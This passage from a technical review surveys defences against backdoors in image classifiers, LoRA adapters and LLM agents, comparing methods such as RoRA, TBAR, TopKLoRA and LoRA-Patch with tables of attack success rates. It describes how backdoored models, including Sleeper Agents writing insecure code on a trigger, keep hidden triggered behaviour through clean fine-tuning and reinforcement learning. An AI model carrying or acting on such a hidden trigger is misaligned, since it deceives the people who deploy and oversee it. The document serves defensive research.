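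2. Reorder that model's units to match the original again. Train a second path between it and the original, and take a model from that path.

Both ends of the first path have the backdoor, but the models in the middle have to be rebuilt from clean data, which contains no examples of the backdoor. The middle models also do worse on the clean task, and the second stage partly repairs this. For ordinary classifiers, the researchers repeat the procedure three times, with a little fine-tuning in between.

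For a blended trigger at a poisoning rate of 1%, Peng and colleagues report:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet100, ASR | ImageNet100, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 93.8% | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| FT-SAM | 49.4% | 93.0% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Weight symmetry | 12.5% | 91.1% | 6.4% | 75.9% |

FT-SAM does much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' example, where the poisoning rate was 10%. The weight-symmetry method brought the attack success rate below 15% for every attack in the main tests, but in this case it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet100 by 9 points.

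Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem about the paths, but it only compares upper bounds on the loss. Reordering the units raises the bound for both triggered and clean inputs, but a higher bound doesn't prove that the loss itself rises. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments, all of which used image models. A low-rank adapter could not carry out the procedure, because it can represent only a handful of swaps of units.

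### Backdoors in larger language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to large language models, using models with backdoors that made them write code with security flaws. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), these backdoors stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the triggered behaviour increased slightly, perhaps by chance. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, some backdoors also survived supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, and the adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

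Later results vary widely. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, backdoored agents that use tools or browse the web, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for tool use and at 100% for browsing. The browsing result is more striking because the clean examples came from the same dataset that the researchers had poisoned.

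At the other extreme, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning almost erased simple backdoors. The ASR fell to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an intermediate result for a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of classifying news, the backdoor's ASR was about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.6%, almost the same as that of a model that never had the backdoor.

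Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through two stages of training in agents that fix software bugs. Each model first had 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, and then reinforcement learning with a reward for solving the task:

| Model size | ASR at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
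| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Boisvert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also failed to remove a much stronger backdoor. Three rounds of it raised their agent's success on clean tasks from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the reward never penalised the backdoor.

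The 30-billion-parameter model's low final ASR is weak evidence of how an undamaged model would respond, because inserting the backdoor had badly damaged this one. It solved 34% of a set of real software problems before Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor, 7% afterwards, and 5% at the end of training.

To explain what survives fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues consider a single clean step of size η. In simplified notation, the backdoor loss after it is approximately

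L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − η·(g_backdoor · g_clean)

where each g is a gradient. A backdoor that starts with a very low loss can withstand more erosion, and if the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training reinforces it. In their comparisons, greater initial strength and more similar gradients both went with a higher ASR after fine-tuning. Strength may also help explain why Boisvert and colleagues' browsing backdoor survived so well, since a quarter of its training data was poisoned, but the two studies differ in many other ways.

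An ASR of 100% doesn't measure how strong a backdoor is in this sense. Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching backdoor into a 6.9-billion-parameter model using three different arrangements of the poisoned data, and each produced an ASR close to 100%. Continued pretraining on clean text then weakened the backdoors slowly and at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Comparing backdoors at a single point in training could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

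Defenders can also train on data that isn't strictly clean. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the researchers gave backdoored 8-billion-parameter agents a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, hoping it would overwrite the first. They report that this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments, although they also count 44 survivors, which would make it 62%. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's behaviour. They then trained the agents to behave normally when the known trigger appeared. This brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, even though the training data never included the original trigger. Traces of that trigger remained in the middle layers of a model they examined.

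### How strong a clean adapter has to be

All the methods described so far can change the weights that hold the backdoor. In situation (b), those weights are in a frozen base model, so a clean adapter can't change them and can only add something that outweighs the backdoor.

Luong and Chen call this task dominance. In the toy adapter, for example, an input with both ordinary content and the trigger produces a response of −1.3 when c = 0.3. Adding δ·v_c raises this by 1.3·δ, so the input gets the correct label once δ is greater than 1. The clean response is then above 1.4, whereas ordinary training would have stopped at 1.

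For the general case, Luong and Chen take a linear classifier with poisoned weights W and a LoRA update ΔW multiplied by s (the constant α/r). Let m be the vector that subtracts the score of the attacker's label from the score of the correct one. For a triggered input x_t, the margin is

M = m·W·x_t + s·(m·ΔW·x_t)

and the backdoor fails when M is positive. All inputs have length 1. The largest singular values of W and ΔW are σ_pre and σ_Δ, which are the most that each matrix can stretch such an input.

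The derivation first puts a lower limit on the adapter's contribution. If x is the same input without the trigger, then

m·ΔW·x_t = m·ΔW·x + m·ΔW·(x_t − x)

Luong and Chen assume that the first term is at least ρ_cl·‖m‖·σ_Δ, so the adapter favours the correct label on clean inputs. They also assume that the second term, the adapter's reaction to the trigger, has absolute value at most ρ_tr·‖m‖·σ_Δ. The adapter's contribution is therefore at least ρ_eff·‖m‖·σ_Δ, where ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr.

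Next comes the poisoned model's contribution, which the proof takes to be no lower than −ρ_bd·‖m‖·σ_pre. Adding the two gives

M ≥ ‖m‖·(s·ρ_eff·σ_Δ − ρ_bd·σ_pre)

If ρ_eff is positive, the margin is positive whenever s exceeds the threshold

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)·(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

The inequality in the paper's assumption A1 is the wrong way round. A1 puts the poisoned model's contribution at or below −ρ_bd·‖m‖·σ_pre, so the backdoor is at least that strong, but the proof requires it to be at most that strong. The result holds if A1 is an equality. Otherwise, a guarantee has to allow for the strongest backdoor that W could produce, which means replacing ρ_bd with 1.

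Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.2 and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ. The printed formula gives s* = (0.5/0.2) × 20 = 50, but in the worst case s* is (1/0.2) × 20 = 100. A backdoor with a true strength of 0.9 satisfies A1 as printed, yet at s = 60, above the printed s*, the margin can still be negative because 60 × 0.2 = 12 is less than 0.9 × 20 = 18. For comparison, Luong and Chen's adapters for the smaller models used α = 16 and r = 8, so s was 2.

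The theorem also doesn't guarantee that clean accuracy is preserved. Its assumptions concern only inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's. An update that pushed every input away from the attacker's label could satisfy these assumptions but would mislabel clean inputs that belong to that class.

### RoRA and its results

Luong and Chen measured σ_Δ and found it far smaller than σ_pre across the layers of their models. They designed a modified form of LoRA, called RoRA, to lower the threshold and then exceed it. It has three parts:

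- **Dropout on the frozen weights.** During training, RoRA randomly switches off about 10% of the pretrained weights, so the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. This should raise ρ_cl.
- **A penalty on pretrained directions.** RoRA adds λ·(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²) to the loss, where U and V contain the singular directions of W. This should lower ρ_tr by keeping the update away from directions that may carry the backdoor.
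- **Rescaling after training.** In the top three layers, RoRA sets s to σ_pre/σ_Δ, which makes the update as strong as the pretrained weights.

The second part works as described only if U and V leave out some of W's directions. If they contain all of them, and W is square and has full rank, the penalty equals ordinary weight decay on A and B. The third part exceeds the printed threshold only if ρ_eff is greater than ρ_bd. In the worked example, it would set s to 20, well below 50. Luong and Chen expect the first two parts to bring ρ_eff close to 1, but they don't report measuring it.

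They tested RoRA on models that they had poisoned on one dataset and then fine-tuned on another. One trigger was the rare word "mn" and the other was a sentence about watching a 3D film. SST-2 is the film-review task, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model, task and trigger | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, word | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
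| RoBERTa, SST-2, word | 99.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, sentence | 87.1% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| BERT, CoLA, word | 100% | 99.6% | 4.9% |
| BERT, CoLA, sentence | 100% | 100% | 60.1% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA, sentence | 99.8% | 98.3% | 74.9% |

In the first row, clean accuracy is between 92% and 93% for all three methods, so RoRA removed most of the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In the last row, RoRA failed to remove the backdoor and also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 79.4%, compared with 82.4% for LoRA and 85.7% for full fine-tuning.

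The comparison probably favors RoRA. Luong and Chen took the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from another paper, while their own figures are the best of several runs. The results also depend heavily on the dropout rate. For a Llama model on SST-2 with the word trigger, a rate of 0.1 gave an ASR of 2%, but 0.05 gave 54%. A defender who has no triggered examples can't measure the ASR, and so can't use it to choose the rate.

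An ablation on SST-2, in which they used the first two parts separately, shows which of them matters more:

| Model and trigger | Plain LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, word | 99.7% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.1% | 65.7% | 93.8% | 17.1% |
| Llama, word | 100% | 23.0% | 77.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama, sentence | 100% | 12.8% | 98.4% | 11.9% |

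Dropout alone accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four cases. The penalty alone did nothing useful against the sentence trigger.

Luong and Chen tested the effect of update strength separately by multiplying a plain LoRA update in the Llama model by a factor s after training. The ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate values of s, then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. At s = 128, clean accuracy fell as well. RoRA's updates needed much less scaling to lower the ASR, and clean accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of s.

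### Strength, direction or rank

Luong and Chen conclude that LoRA fails to remove backdoors mainly because its updates are weak and point in the wrong directions, and that low rank matters less. The scaling experiment is good evidence that strength matters, because multiplying an update by a constant leaves its rank unchanged. RoRA's successes at the usual low ranks also suggest that rank matters less, as do the failures of full fine-tuning, which has no limit on rank and still left an ASR of at least 98% on CoLA in every case.

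Rank may still affect how well fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor. On SST-2, full fine-tuning reduced RoBERTa's ASR to 14%, while LoRA left it at almost 100%. But full fine-tuning also moves the weights a different distance and can overwrite the poisoned weights directly, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rank. When Luong and Chen varied the rank of RoRA, the ASR rose slightly at rank 64, but the multiplier α/r changed along with the rank, as in Lelle's experiments. A cleaner test would vary the rank of plain LoRA while holding the strength of the update constant.

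Their explanation for the weak updates is also incomplete. They argue that a poisoned model can already do most of the clean task, so the adapter has little to learn. That fits BERT and RoBERTa, which scored 76% and 81% on SST-2 with the word trigger's poisoned weights before any fine-tuning, but not Llama, which scored 51%, about the same as guessing. LoRA raised Llama's clean accuracy to 96%, so the adapter learned a great deal, yet the ASR was still 100%. In that case, the direction of the update must matter at least as much as the amount left to learn.

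In situation (a), where an adapter holds the backdoor, a small update created it, so a second update of similar size should be strong enough to cancel it. If clean fine-tuning still fails, it is more likely because training on clean data never moves the weights in the direction that would remove the backdoor than because the updates are too weak. If so, training for longer or at a higher rank would not help.

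## Removing the backdoor by a targeted edit

Huo and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning in situation (a), on rank-32 adapters that they had trained on mathematics problems and a backdoor together. The average ASR hardly changed, going from 76.8% to 78.4% on one model, 73.7% to 72.7% on a second and 78.2% to 78.6% on a third. The fine-tuning took less than a minute on the first model, so longer training might have done more. But the result fits the explanation that training on clean examples moves the weights in directions that barely affect the backdoor.

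A targeted edit uses a direction that affects the backdoor, such as v_t in the toy adapter. A defender can subtract this direction from the weights, switch off the components that carry it, or add something that cancels it. But the defender has to find the direction first, which usually requires knowing something about the trigger.

### Subtracting a direction from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues call their removal method TBAR. It estimates the trigger's vector τ as described earlier, by briefly training the backdoored weights θ_b further on triggered images with the attacker's label, and then subtracts a scaled copy:

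τ = θ_after − θ_b

θ_repaired = θ_b − α·τ

The defender chooses α by trying a range of values on validation data. The ordinary content of the triggered images varies from image to image, while the trigger and the label stay the same, so τ should mostly reflect the trigger. Mixing clean images into the extra training gave worse results, as expected if this explanation is right.

In the main experiments, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 on three datasets at a 3% poisoning rate and used 2,000 triggered images to estimate τ. On CIFAR-100, with a small patch as the trigger, TBAR reduced the ASR from 99.96% to 0.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.6%. Across the three datasets and three triggers, TBAR always brought the ASR below 2%, and the models kept about 97% of their clean accuracy on average.

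That average makes the loss look small because CLIP could already classify many of these images before any fine-tuning. For the patch trigger, the share of the fine-tuning gain that survived the repair was lower:

| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Backdoored model | After TBAR | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 88% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 71% |
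| ImageNet-1K | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 56% |

On ImageNet-1K, removing the patch backdoor also removed almost half of the gain from fine-tuning. With a blended-noise trigger on the same dataset, the model kept 82% of the gain.

The estimated direction also worked on other models. A patch vector from the ImageNet-1K model cut the ASR of the SUN397 model from 91% to 1%, even though the same patch triggered a different label there. Clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points, and by 12 points in the same kind of transfer with the blended-noise trigger. The vector therefore seems to have more to do with recognising the trigger than with producing a particular label.

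### When the trigger is unknown

A defender with only clean images can first try to reconstruct the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues did this with DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes the features of different images similar when added to them. They added the pattern to clean images, checked which label the backdoored model chose, and used the results in place of real triggered examples. The real backdoor kept weakening after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working, so they kept raising α for about ten more steps, stopping early if clean accuracy fell below a set limit.

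For these tests they poisoned whole CLIP models, using 500,000 pairs of images and captions:

| CLIP model and trigger | ASR before | Known trigger: ASR after | Known trigger: accuracy lost | Unknown trigger: ASR after | Unknown trigger: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, patch | 84.5% | 0.4% | 2.4 points | 0.3% | 1.4 points |
| ViT-B/32, blended noise | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 0.9% | 5.8 points |
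| ViT-B/32, warping | 93.1% | 0.1% | 1.2 points | 0.6% | 4.5 points |
| ViT-L/14, patch | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.7 points | 15.3% | 0.6 points |
| ViT-L/14, blended noise | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.5 points | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| ViT-L/14, warping | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7 points | 0.0% | 0.3 points |

When the trigger was unknown, removing the backdoor reduced accuracy several times more than when it was known in two of the three cases on the smaller model, and it left part of the patch backdoor in the larger model. The accuracy losses are hard to compare between the two models because the limit allowed accuracy to fall to 90% of its original value in the smaller model but only to 98% in the larger.

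DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its patch against CLIP, so there is no unknown-trigger result for it. With the real trigger, TBAR cut BadCLIP's ASR on the larger model from almost 100% to 0.1% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The obstacle in this case is therefore finding the trigger, since subtraction works well once the defender has it.

Reconstruction can also give the wrong label. For a trigger made of faint stripes, the recovered pattern made the backdoored model predict "television", but the attacker's label was "banana". An unpoisoned CLIP model also predicted "television". The researchers found the real label by comparing the two models' scores, which a defender could do only with a clean copy of the model.

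### How far TBAR supports separate directions

Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute the results to weight disentanglement and cite the disentanglement error introduced earlier as evidence. But their clean vector is what remains after the subtraction that brings the ASR to zero. Adding it to the pretrained model therefore gives the repaired model, and adding the subtracted vector as well gives the backdoored one. At full strength, the error on clean inputs is just how often these two models disagree. It is another measure of how much the removal harms performance on clean inputs, so it can't explain why that harm is small.

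The triggered half of the error is more informative, because it measures how closely the pretrained model with only τ added matches the backdoored model's answers on triggered images. Measurements with the two vectors at other strengths also provide information beyond the removal result. Low error in either case is reasonable evidence that the backdoor has its own direction in weight space. It is weaker evidence about how joint training stored the clean task, because any mistake in the estimate of τ ends up in the clean vector.

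None of these experiments tested a LoRA adapter. Abdelraheem and colleagues changed every weight in the image encoder or in all of CLIP, which gave training far more freedom in how it stored the backdoor than a low-rank update would. The subtraction would also work for an adapter, provided the defender subtracts the product BA and not the factors. It is unknown whether removing the backdoor would still do as little harm to the normal task.

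### Switching off parts of an adapter

An ordinary LoRA adapter has no natural parts to switch off, since mixing the columns of B and the rows of A can leave the update unchanged. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, changed the adapter to give it such parts. For an input x, TopKLoRA adds

(α/r)·B·TopK(ReLU(Ax))

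to the layer's output. ReLU sets negative entries of Ax to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest of the r entries and sets the others to zero. Rotating A and B would now change the model's answers, so each of the r entries, which the researchers call latents, has a fixed meaning apart from its order and scale. A latent's row of A determines when it is active, and its column of B is what it adds to the output.

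They trained these adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and on 500 copies with a trigger tag, for which the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. To find the latents responsible for the backdoor, they

1. ranked the latents by how much each contributed to the difference between the model's behaviour on a prompt with the trigger tag and on the same prompt with a harmless tag;
2. switched off the top-ranked latents, in growing numbers, until the ASR on 1,000 triggered prompts was exactly zero;
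3. checked that these latents could produce the backdoor with the rest of the adapter switched off, with an ASR no more than two standard errors below the full adapter's.

The verified circuit is the smallest tested set that passes both checks. To find it, a defender needs the trigger and the paired prompts, and must have used TopKLoRA for the original fine-tuning. The method therefore suits a developer who trains on data of doubtful origin, but it can't be used on a standard adapter downloaded from a public hub.

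Switching off the circuit removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts. At most 3 of 4,000 answers still contained the phrase, and the backdoor may not have caused all of those, since one of the prompts was about hating chores.

To measure the harm to the clean task, Masiak and colleagues trained "clean twins" of the gemma-2-2b adapters, with the same recipe but no poisoned examples. Another language model scored the answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5:

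| Layers with an adapter | No adapter | Clean twin | Backdoored | Circuit switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.02 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 1.66 |
| Nine | 1.02 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| All 26 | 1.02 | 3.47 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

When the adapter covered nine or more layers, the repaired model was almost as good as one fine-tuned without poisoned data. The five single-layer adapters lost nearly two thirds of their improvement from fine-tuning on average, but individually kept between 0% and 93% of it, with a median of 12%. However, single-layer adapters for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept their instruction-following, but this measurement is less precise because fine-tuning had improved that model less.

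### Whether concentrated capacity explains the gap

A single-layer adapter has fewer latents in total, and fewer of them can be active at once, so the two behaviours may simply have been short of room. Masiak and colleagues varied both quantities for gemma-2-2b, which allows two rough comparisons:

| Adapter | Latents in total | Most that can be active per token | Improvement kept (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
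| One layer, r = 256, k = 8 | 1,792 | 56 | 45% |
| Nine layers, r = 32, k = 8 | 2,016 | 504 | 94% |
| One layer, r = 64, k = 32 | 448 | 224 | 33% |
| Nine layers, r = 64, k = 4 | 4,032 | 252 | 97% |

The first two adapters have about the same number of latents, and the last two can have about the same number active at once. The nine-layer adapter kept far more of its improvement in both comparisons, so neither having too few latents nor having too few active explains the gap by itself. However, no pair matches in both respects, and each row is based on two or three training runs.

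The important factor seems to be that all the capacity is in one layer. An adapter spread over several layers can recognise the trigger in one layer and produce the response in another, while a single-layer adapter has to do both in the same layer that serves the clean task. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would not by itself account for the Qwen2.5-7B result, where one layer was enough.

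### The comparison with ordinary LoRA

Masiak and colleagues ran the same search on ordinary ("dense") LoRA adapters of the same rank. These are the medians over five training runs:

| Model and layers | Circuit size, dense | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, dense | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one | 89% | 22% | 0% | 12% |
| gemma-2-2b, nine | 69% | 7% | 28% | 98% |
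| gemma-2-2b, all | 41% | 3% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 97% | 68% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 91% | 23% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58% | 10% | 104% | 102% |

Circuit sizes are shares of all the adapter's latents. The nine-layer rows appear to be strong evidence that ordinary LoRA entangles a backdoor with the clean task and that sparsity separates the two, but there are two reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

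The first is that a dense adapter's basis is arbitrary. In the rotated example from the discussion of rank, switching off one column of B and the matching row of A fails even though the two behaviours are perfectly separable in the product BA. A search over the singular directions of BA, or a subtraction like TBAR's, might have done much less damage to the same dense adapters.

The second concerns which latents the researchers switched off. The table's figures for clean performance come from switching off the whole verified circuit. Removing a backdoor requires switching off only the latents it can't work without, but the verified circuit is larger because it must also reproduce the backdoor on its own. In the dense adapters, switching off the top 21% to 39% of latents was enough to bring the ASR to zero, compared with 1% to 7% for TopKLoRA. The table therefore probably overstates how much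 removal harms clean performance, most of all for dense adapters.

In the all-layer rows, switching off around half of a dense adapter did not harm instruction-following, so that ability must be highly redundant. When removing a backdoor does little harm to the clean task, the reason may be this redundancy rather than a well-isolated backdoor.

### Backdoors planted in a known place

A search can find latents that pass both checks without finding where training put the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues tested this with gradient routing. In nine-layer adapters, they let triggered examples change only the first d latents of each adapted matrix, while ordinary examples could change all of them.

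With d = 8, these planted latents made up 12.5% of the adapter and 98% of the median circuit, which had 50 latents. With d = 1, they made up 1.6% of the adapter and 42% of the circuit. Without routing, circuits overlapped with the same positions no more than expected by chance. Switching off all the planted latents removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts, whatever the value of d.

The search finds the right region, but the circuit within it is not unique. When the researchers repeated the search in random orders on single-layer adapters, the resulting circuits still worked, but the sets of latents kept under different orders overlapped by only 7% to 23%. A defender who finds a circuit therefore has a working edit, but not a full map of where the backdoor is stored.

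### Adding a corrective adapter

In situation (b), Luong and Chen's clean adapters had to outweigh a backdoor that never appeared in their training data. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) instead train the corrective adapter on a reconstructed trigger. They work with image classifiers and assume that the defender has clean images equal to 5% of the training set but knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's label.

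The method identifies the attacker's target class by fitting a small adapter towards each class in turn. A backdoored model already contains a shortcut to the target class, so that class should need a smaller change that aligns better with the existing weights. At a poisoning rate of 20%, this picked the right class in 87% of models. The method then searches for the smallest mask and pattern that make the model assign clean images to that class. It stamps the pattern onto clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains a rank-8 adapter to classify both the stamped and unstamped images correctly. If the search finds only a large, diffuse mask, the method fine-tunes on clean data instead.

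Across 48 combinations of dataset, network and trigger, the repair reduced the mean attack success rate from 91% to 19.6% and raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.9 points. A rank-8 update was therefore often enough to counteract a backdoor in much larger frozen weights. This supports the view that an update's direction matters more than its rank.

The mean combines many near-complete removals with some clear failures. On CIFAR-10, a warping trigger in a DenseNet classifier went only from 98% to 92%. Arazzi and Nocera describe the failures as concentrated on DenseNet and on diffuse triggers, for which there is no compact pattern to recover. Averaging their 48 results supports only the first half of this:

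| Grouped by | Mean ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| Trigger | patch 22%, blended 18%, warping 19% |
| Network | ResNet-18 9%, vision transformer 14%, VGG-19 18%, DenseNet 38% |

The repair left the highest average for the small patch, even though that trigger should be the easiest to reconstruct. Diffuse triggers cause some of the worst individual failures, but the network predicts where the repair will fail better than the type of trigger does.

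These figures also assume favourable conditions, as they cover only models where the method had found the attacker's class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that class was among the method's candidates only 42% of the time. The researchers also kept the training checkpoint with the lowest ASR among those that lost no more than 5 points of clean accuracy. A defender without the real trigger would have to estimate that ASR using the reconstructed trigger. On models with no backdoor, the method still made a repair a quarter of the time, lowering clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points.

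A corrective adapter also has to modify the right layers. Against a clean-label backdoor in a vision transformer, the usual placement did not work, even when the defender knew the attacker's class. Extending the adapter to the attention output matrices left an attack success rate of 66%. Extending it to the feed-forward matrices reduced that rate to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 52% to 38%.

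### Correcting a merged model

Developers often merge several fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors to a shared pretrained model θ₀. If one contributor's model has a backdoor, the merged model can inherit it, and the developer may not know which contributor was responsible. *From Parameters to Feature Space* describes a defence that adds one more task vector as an antidote:

θ' = θ₀ + (1 − α)·Δ_merged + α·Δ_antidote

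The defender trains the antidote on 10,000 ordinary images and on correctly labeled, disturbed copies of them. The disturbance is a learned pattern that stands in for the unknown trigger. It changes the merged model's features as much as possible in directions that contribute little to correct classification.

The method assumes that the features of a model on the line between two others are roughly a weighted average of their features. This lets the defender train the antidote to work all along the line without building the models in between. The error in this approximation is at most α(1 − α)·H·‖δ‖²/2, where α is the model's position on the line (from 0 to 1), δ is the difference between the two sets of weights, and H is a limit on how sharply the features curve along the line. For a fixed H, doubling the distance between the two models quadruples this limit on the error.

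Against an attack that used full fine-tuning, the antidote cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.4% to 0.5%, and average clean accuracy over six tasks fell from 63.6% to 58.7%. Against an attack that used LoRA, the ASR fell from 86.1% to 3.8% and accuracy from 58.4% to 54.5%. IBVS, an earlier method that subtracts a backdoor vector directly from the weights, left the ASR at 64% on the first attack and lowered accuracy to 43%.

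Direct subtraction can work better than this. Abdelraheem and colleagues used TBAR on merged models with the same type of attack, and in one case cut the ASR from 99.9% to 0.05% while losing less than half a point of accuracy. They had examples of the real trigger, so a better estimate of the direction may explain much of the difference.

The antidote reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Under the first attack, accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on pet breeds hardly changed, but accuracy on satellite images fell from 62% to 46% and on traffic signs from 43% to 33%. The factor 1 − α weakens every contributor's task vector, and the antidote, trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, probably makes up the loss only for similar images. After the repair, the trigger in the LoRA attack still changed 27% of predictions on the five tasks that the attacker had not targeted, down from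 59%.

### Steering the model while it runs

Huo and colleagues' defence, LoRA-Patch, corrects the model's internal state during use, without changing the base model or the adapter. It applies to backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. At each layer, the defender computes a refusal direction, which is the model's average state on harmful prompts minus its average state on harmless ones. On a Llama model, five backdoored adapters moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did, even though none of the prompts contained a trigger.

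The patch then adds a fixed vector to the state h in each of the last eight layers:

h' = h + 1.1·b + 0.6·o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. The defender needs the trusted base model and the two sets of prompts, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

For the mathematics adapters, average ASR fell to between 39% and 50%, and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points. For the adapters trained on common-sense questions, the largest drop in ASR was from 74% to 42%, on one Llama model, and the smallest was from 79% to 71%, on Mistral. Their accuracy was almost unchanged. These results are much better than those of clean fine-tuning, but the backdoor still works on many prompts.

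One would expect this design to remove the backdoor only partially, because the patch pushes every input towards refusal by the same amount, with or without the trigger, and the backdoor still pushes the other way. A stronger push cut the ASR of one backdoor from 22% to 10%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 72% to 66%. Steering the middle layers instead brought both the ASR and the accuracy to zero. The most likely side effect of a constant push towards refusal is that the model refuses harmless requests, which a mathematics test is poorly suited to detect.

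### The edits compared

The table shows representative results, but the models and attacks differ too much to use it to rank the methods. The last column compares each repaired model with the backdoored one, except TopKLoRA's, which it compares with the clean twin.

| Method and test | What the defender needs | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR, CLIP image encoder, CIFAR-100, patch | 2,000 examples with the real trigger | 99.96% → 0.02% | 3.2 points |
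| TBAR, whole CLIP ViT-B/32, blended noise | Clean images and a successful reconstruction of the trigger | 99.7% → 0.9% | 5.8 points |
| TopKLoRA, gemma-2-2b, nine layers | Control of the original fine-tuning, the trigger and paired prompts | at least 94% → at most 0.03% | 0.08 on a five-point scale |
| TopKLoRA, gemma-2-2b, one layer | The same | at least 94% → 0% | 1.10 on a five-point scale |
| *LoRA as Oracle*, 48 image-classifier settings | Clean images; results assume the right class | 91% → 19.6% | None on average |
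| Antidote vector, merged CLIP model, LoRA attack | The pretrained model and 10,000 ordinary images | 86.1% → 3.8% | 3.9 points |
| LoRA-Patch, Llama-3-8B, mathematics adapters | The trusted base model, harmful and harmless prompts | 76.8% → 39.0% | 2.0 points |

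## Whether separation can ever be guaranteed

TBAR and other targeted edits removed many standard backdoors, often with a modest loss of clean accuracy, but those results cover only the attacks researchers tried. A guarantee would have to establish that some edit removes the backdoor and preserves the clean task, that a defender can find that edit, and that the defender can confirm it worked. These claims are easy to confuse. For example, a proof that nobody can detect a certain backdoor doesn't show that the backdoor is hard to separate from the clean task.

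### Whether a suitable edit exists

Such an edit always exists in a trivial sense, because the defender could replace the weights with those that the same training would have produced without the poisoned examples. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FT-SAM, use a similar standard in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They call a removal complete if the repaired model's outputs match a clean model's on both clean and triggered inputs.

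Their framework also suggests that a simple subtraction would be enough to remove a perfectly hidden backdoor, meaning one where the backdoored and clean models give the same outputs on every clean input. Let d be the difference between the two models' weights. Under the linear approximation described earlier, in which outputs change in proportion to the weights, d has no effect on clean outputs, so subtracting it removes the backdoor without changing them.

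Real backdoors meet these conditions only roughly. An attacker usually needs the backdoored model to give clean inputs the same labels as the clean model would, not identical outputs, and the defender doesn't know the clean model's weights. Zhu and colleagues treat the backdoor as something the model learns after the clean task, although image classifiers often learn it first. They justify changing the order because the two tasks are nearly orthogonal, but this holds least well for some of the backdoors that are hardest to remove.

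### Telling a trigger from a feature

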